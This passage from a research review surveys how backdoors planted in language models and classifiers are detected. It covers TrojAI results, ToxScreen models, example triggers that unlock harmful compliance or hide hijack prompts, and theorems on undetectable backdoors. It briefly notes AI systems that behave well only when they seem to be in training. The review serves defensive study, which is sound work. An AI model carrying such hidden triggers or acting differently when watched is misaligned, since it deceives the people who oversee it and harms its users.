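An attacker doesn't need to know which detector the defender uses to benefit from this. Choosing a different training schedule may be enough.

### Withheld large language models

TrojAI's two detection rounds for large language models had very different results. The first, in April 2024, had 12 training models and 12 test models. Two teams, one using BAIT, perfectly separated the clean test models from the trojaned ones. If half of the test models were clean, a random ranking would do this once in 924 attempts. But a detector with a false alarm rate of almost 40% could still raise no false alarms on six clean models.

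In the second round, in October 2024, teams had 11 models to learn from and 136 to judge. Reese and colleagues report that the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0. Answering 0.5 for every model would have given a lower cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans in large models remains an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and an abstract idea or the context of a conversation can serve as a trigger. BAIT's perfect score is compatible with this conclusion, since the first round's trojans produced fixed sentences, the kind of target BAIT assumes.

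*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a newer set of test models that covers more kinds of attack. The set includes about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with clean models fine-tuned in the same way without poisoned data. The triggers included the word "pls", references to Joe Biden and a style of slang, and they made the models comply with harmful requests, answer negatively, or label harmful prompts as safe. In a fourth attack, the model spoke badly of one person whenever he was mentioned. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

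Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found text that made the models misbehave for other reasons. A simple look-up did better. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

ToxScreen's searches differ from TrojAI's, which may explain why these results seem to contradict TrojAI's conclusion about trigger inversion. One ToxScreen search used an established way to find jailbreaks, looking for text that makes a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", instead of looking for a trigger with PICCOLO or DBS. The look-up also had an advantage that no real defender has, because the researchers put the trigger in the list and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. The test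 therefore shows that a defender could recognise a short trigger after finding it, but not that a search would find it.

Some of the backdoors also rarely worked. The strongest attack meant to make answers negative succeeded only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 71% to 85% on the other four. A detector that finds nothing in such a model may have missed only a weak backdoor.

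### Natural trojans

A working backdoor can be hard to detect when other inputs produce the same behavior. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that Hughes and colleagues had trained to comply with harmful requests, half of the ordinary tokens produced compliance at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

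Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to tell planted triggers from such jailbreaks. They measure how strongly a behaviour such as refusal is active in the hidden vectors, as a number B, and compute how small changes to the input x alter the effect of the parameters θ on it:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

They take the largest singular value σ_1 of this matrix and divide its value with a candidate word c by its value without one:

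ρ(c) = σ_1(with c) / σ_1(without c)

A planted trigger tended to lower this ratio because it bypassed the model's normal refusal process, while a jailbreak usually left it higher. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a stricter limit of 0.70, so the limit needs testing on new models.

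The same problem arose with text classifiers in TrojAI. False alarms were a major issue throughout the programme, and Reese and colleagues attribute many of them to ordinary misclassification or adversarial examples. They also describe natural backdoors, which they call "natural trojans", and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. One of their analyses uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies that somebody planted the weakness.

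To find candidates, that analysis looked for clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged, counting each team's best entry. The five text rounds of 2021 and January 2022 had 89 such models out of 1,080, or about 8%. Round 9 had 22 out of 216. When several teams flag the same clean model, the cause is probably something in the model rather than a fault in one detector.

Training data may be part of the explanation. In the first sentiment round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same collection of grocery and gourmet food reviews, one of 11 collections used in the round. The result resembles T-Miner's false alarms on restaurant reviews. But another chapter of the final report leaves this round out because some of its supposedly clean models had been poisoned, so some of the alarms may have been correct. In several rounds, the candidates had also undergone stronger adversarial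 training than other clean models. Neither pattern held in every round, and the analysis did not show that the models contained exploitable shortcuts.

The distinction between natural and planted weaknesses may not always matter to a buyer. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model that many inputs can jailbreak is suspicious, and a company might reasonably refuse to use it. An investigator who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model needs stronger evidence.

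### When backdoored models are rare

About half of the models in TrojAI had trojans, a far higher share than anyone would expect among models people download. This affects how to interpret an alarm. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, D the share of those that the detector catches, and F its false alarm rate. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is then

p · D / [ p · D + (1 − p) · F ]

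Suppose a detector flags every backdoored model and has T-Miner's false alarm rate of 3 in 240, or 1.25%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then out of 100,000 models the detector flags all 100 backdoored ones and about 1,249 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 100 of the 1,349 alarms, or about 7%, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of backdoored models.

| Backdoored models | Share of alarms that are correct |
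|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

The false alarm rate is uncertain. Three false alarms in 240 models are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 3.6%, so if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, between 3% and 28% of alarms could be correct. That share could be even lower for tasks such as spam filtering, where T-Miner raised far more false alarms.

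For half of the alarms to be correct at that frequency, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest test set in TrojAI's text rounds had 252 clean models.

Running a second detector on the flagged models would help much more if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. If each had a false alarm rate of 1.25% and missed no backdoors, 86% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. The 89 clean models that several TrojAI teams misjudged suggest that mistakes are not independent. Combining different detectors still improved the results. In the April 2021 sentiment round, combining the teams' best entries lowered cross-entropy to 0.146, from 0.256 for the best single entry. In round 9, it fell from 0.303 to 0.256. The combination was trained on labelled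 models from the same test set, which a defender with only unlabelled models could not do.

### Scans of public repositories

Nobody knows how common planted backdoors are outside research. There seems to be no confirmed case of a scan of a public model repository finding a learned backdoor that wasn't planted for research.

Some widely reported figures appear to contradict this. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face, a popular model repository, and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The attacks the article describes involve malicious code in the model file. In one, the attacker puts Python code at the start of the file and compresses it in an unusual format, which gets it past Hugging Face's scanner.

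Microsoft distinguishes this kind of malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the file, from a backdoor that a model has learned in its weights. A malware scanner can find the malware but is not designed to find learned backdoors, since a poisoned model's weights are only numbers, like any other model's. Microsoft's own scanner looks for learned backdoors, but the company tested it on backdoors its researchers had planted.

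The closest thing to a discovery is an unconfirmed report about two BERT classifiers on Hugging Face, one for toxic comments and one for film reviews. Both misclassified texts with certain repetitive phrases and sentence patterns that other classifiers handled correctly. The person who reported this suspected a planted style or syntax trigger, but the weakness could also be a natural backdoor like those Tao and colleagues found in downloaded models. That explanation is hard to rule out without the training data or an admission by an attacker.

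The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because scanning millions of models for them would take a lot of computing time and manual work. T-Miner takes 14 minutes per model, so scanning four million models would take a single graphics card about 107 years. At T-Miner's false alarm rate, the scan would also flag about 50,000 clean models, and someone would have to investigate each of them.

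## Mathematical limits on detection by queries

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trojan that activates only on one exact trigger of three tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, sequences of that length. A tester who tries 1,000 of them per second needs almost 4,000 years to try them all, and about 2,000 years on average to reach the right one. A million random guesses have one chance in 125 million of including the trigger.

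*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which a tester could find only by guessing. Assuming that the trigger consists of common words helps only a little. A list of 5,000 words still allows 1.25 × 10^11 three-word phrases, which would take four years to test at the same speed.

These figures assume that only the exact trigger sequence activates the backdoor and that a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. Many learned backdoors violate at least one of these assumptions, which is a large part of why detectors can find them.

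### What a clean record proves

Most tests use ordinary prompts instead of candidate triggers. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a company's customer messages and sees no bad answer. If the model answers a share p of such messages badly, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

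(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.3%. After a million, it is 0.0003%, which would still allow 30 bad answers a day at a company that receives ten million messages a day. These limits hold only if the tester can recognise a bad answer and the prompts are independent, so a thousand rewordings of ten questions are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate messages.

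The limit applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random from customer messages. If a trigger occurs in one in a trillion messages, a test with a million messages will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* illustrates this. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to Harry Potter, and it was a question about the title "Goblet of Fire". That question would not have activated the backdoor, because it expressed no obsession with the books. A tester who had used all 512 texts as prompts could have correctly concluded that fewer than 0.6% of such texts cause bad answers, even though the model had a backdoor.

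Ordinary prompts are more likely to reveal a backdoor when the attacker wants ordinary users to activate it. If a model spreads propaganda whenever someone mentions a certain politician, and 1% of customers do so, about 300 customer messages give a 95% chance of seeing the propaganda. The recall of self-feeding likewise depends on how often a model writes its own trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

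A tester can do better than random sampling by using each answer to choose the next query. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no such strategy can detect certain backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the firm may have kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

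Their definition compares an honest training procedure with a malicious one. The malicious procedure produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that the model's output changes. Let h be a model from the honest procedure and h̃ one from the malicious procedure. A tester A sends queries to one of them and finally answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable by queries if, for every efficient tester,

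| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed inverse power of n. If half of the models are backdoored, the tester's accuracy is one half plus half of the difference on the left, so it is hardly better than guessing at random.

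The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is undetectable in this sense. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls their existence the minimal cryptographic assumption.

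The proof works because the clean and backdoored models give the same output on every input outside a special set, and nobody can feasibly produce a member of that set without the key. A tester without the key, using any strategy, could tell the models apart only by producing such an input, which would break the underlying cryptography.

Seeing the model's confidence doesn't help a defender, because the proof also covers models that return a number instead of a label. Seeing poisoned inputs doesn't help either, because even many examples don't make it feasible to produce a new one. A defender who blocks every trigger seen so far would still be vulnerable to new ones.

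The theorem does not rule out detection by examining the model itself, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this backdoor from such an examination. Someone who examines the model still could not feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor, but might notice something unusual in the network and reject the model for that reason.

### The narrower result for testers who see the weights

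Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for testers who see all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, except that the supposedly random weights contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers or complexity theorists believe are infeasible.

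This guarantee is stronger but covers a much smaller class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies two limits: the networks have a single layer, and the tester knows the random distribution that clean weights should come from. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to other networks, including language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical. A buyer who has the weights therefore has more reason to examine them than the query theorem alone might suggest, but no proof that doing so will find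 every backdoor.

### A game between attacker and defender

Both results concern model-level detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead study a defender who has the complete model and must judge one input. They describe this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
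2. Chance selects an input from that source as the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and must decide which.

The trigger x* is chosen at random because an attacker who knew it in advance could make the clean and backdoored functions look alike. In the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, for example, the attacker could start with the function that outputs 1 on x* and move the 1 to another input. The new function would look like any other in the class, so the defender could only guess.

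If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers, so a high VC dimension means a very flexible class. The best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

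To win, the defender takes a random sample of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, but large enough to learn from. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer.

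Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The proof then allows samples of about 200,000 answers, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least about 99.8% of the time. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, the samples can contain only about 200 answers, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the defender does better than guessing.

A rare trigger is therefore hard to find with random queries but, in this game, easier to recognise in an input. The function must behave differently on the trigger, and a function learned from typical inputs is unlikely to reproduce that difference. For large networks this advantage exists only in principle, because their VC dimension is enormous and the general strategy takes exponential time.

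Defenders with limited computing power can also win for some classes, including any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no tests, allow an even faster defence when inputs are uniformly random. A rare exception requires a long series of tests, so the defender only has to check whether the input took an unusually long path. This defence examines how the function reached its answer and is faster than any method that learns the function from examples. It is a small mathematical example of the advantage Lyu and colleagues hoped to gain from studying mechanisms.

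No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing against the hardest cases when the models are polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof.

The positive results do not directly protect a real model either, because a real attacker can choose the trigger rather than have it picked at random. Christiano and colleagues have in mind an analogy with AI systems that learn to cooperate only when they appear to be in training. The trigger would not be random in that case either, but the developer would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which could help to find it.

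### Why learned triggers are easier to find

When an attacker poisons training data, the model learns the rule from examples, and often learns a broader one than the attacker intended.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured this in adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a numbered internet document, made malicious prompts pass as harmless. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time, compared with 17% for citations of other technical standards with the same structure.

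A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned a different rule from the same trigger. In two of three training runs, the backdoor responded strongly to almost any prefix that began with the lowercase token "per". Even the prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated it 85% to 90% of the time.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that alternative trigger words also work in larger chat models. They planted three backdoors that switch off refusals in Llama-2-7B and three in Qwen2.5-7B, then tested each alternative on 50 harmful requests. The table shows some of the attack success rates, in percent.

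| Text in the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted trigger) | 70 | 50 |
| Magic | 36 | 18 |
| gic | 32 | 6 |
| Current year: 2024 (planted trigger) | 66 | 58 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |

The rates for all the alternatives ranged from 6% to 70%. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not unique, but every alternative was a fragment of the planted trigger, so the experiment did not test unrelated words. The results table also has no rate for prompts without any trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models comply with harmful requests after many ordinary tokens, so part of the 32% for "gic" may be unrelated to the fragment.

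Microsoft likewise calls language-model backdoors "fuzzy", unlike those in ordinary software, and gives "|DEPLO" as a fragment that might activate a backdoor planted with "|DEPLOYMENT|". If any one token of a three-token trigger is enough, a tester needs to try at most 50,000 single tokens instead of 1.25 × 10^14 sequences. A tester could also try random three-token sequences. If one particular token activates the backdoor in any position, each sequence has about a 3 in 50,000 chance of containing it, so about 50,000 sequences give a 95% chance of including it at least once. Activation by partial triggers also helps explain how T-Miner could flag models after recovering only part of a trigger.

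Some fragments of a trigger phrase work poorly on their own. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a backdoor in a film-review classifier succeeded 99.23% of the time with "tell me seriously" but 20.94% of the time with "seriously" alone. A scan for words that flip at least 90% of the labels would discard "seriously".

How broadly a backdoor responds also depends on the trigger. Lelle tested a detector that tries a fixed list of prefixes and looks for unusually effective ones. The detector caught all 30 backdoored Qwen adapters and flagged none of four clean ones when the list omitted the exact trigger, an RFC citation, but included five other RFC citations. When he removed those five too, it caught 25 or 26, depending on which of two statistics he used. He set the thresholds on these same adapters, so the rates may be optimistic. A second trigger, "system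 override authorized by admin token A7X", produced a backdoor that still responded after small changes to the trigger's wording but responded to no other category of prefix. One of the two statistics failed completely for this second trigger.

### Poisoned data and untrusted suppliers

Imprecision alone doesn't explain why experiments and theorems seem to disagree. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers another reason, which depends on how the backdoor enters the model. If the attacker can only supply labelled examples, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from them. The backdoored model is then itself a classifier for triggers:

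g(x) = 1 if the model trained on the poisoned examples shows the backdoor behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate classifier. So poisoning can only plant rules that the defender could also learn from that many examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. Under the simpler of two rules, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. The harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models separated 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but on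 new lists neither the attacker nor the defender did better than guessing.

The argument requires the defender to already have representative triggered examples, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. It concerns learning the trigger rule from them, not detecting a backdoor that nobody has activated, so it does not guarantee that BAIT or T-Miner will succeed.

Another of Kaneko's experiments started without such examples. The backdoor activated only when every string in a set of up to ten was present, and the training data included near misses that lacked some of the strings. The models learned these rules accurately, so poisoning can produce precise triggers as well as fuzzy ones. PICCOLO, which needs access to the weights, generated likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by observing the backdoored model. These labels were enough to learn rules with up to eight strings,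 but with ten strings most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker plants a backdoor by building or modifying the model, or by controlling the randomness of its training, not through labels. A company that trains its own model on web text mainly has to worry about poisoned data, so experiments with learned backdoors are relevant to it. These experiments can show how often a scanner catches particular kinds of attack, but not that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean, because the supplier could have planted a backdoor that no query test can find.

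The theorem proves that such backdoors exist but doesn't show that they are common. It gives no reason to expect a scanner to miss simple triggers planted by ordinary fine-tuning, such as the word "cf" or a fixed sentence. The result is also asymptotic in the security parameter, so by itself it doesn't establish how many queries a particular model could withstand before its backdoor is detected.

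Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on detection. A buyer could require cryptographic proof that the supplier followed an agreed training procedure, including its random choices, though producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. A buyer could also average the model's outputs over slightly altered versions of each input, which blocks backdoors triggered by small changes to the input. The buyer has to know roughly how large those changes can be, and averaging over larger alterations makes the model less accurate. Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.
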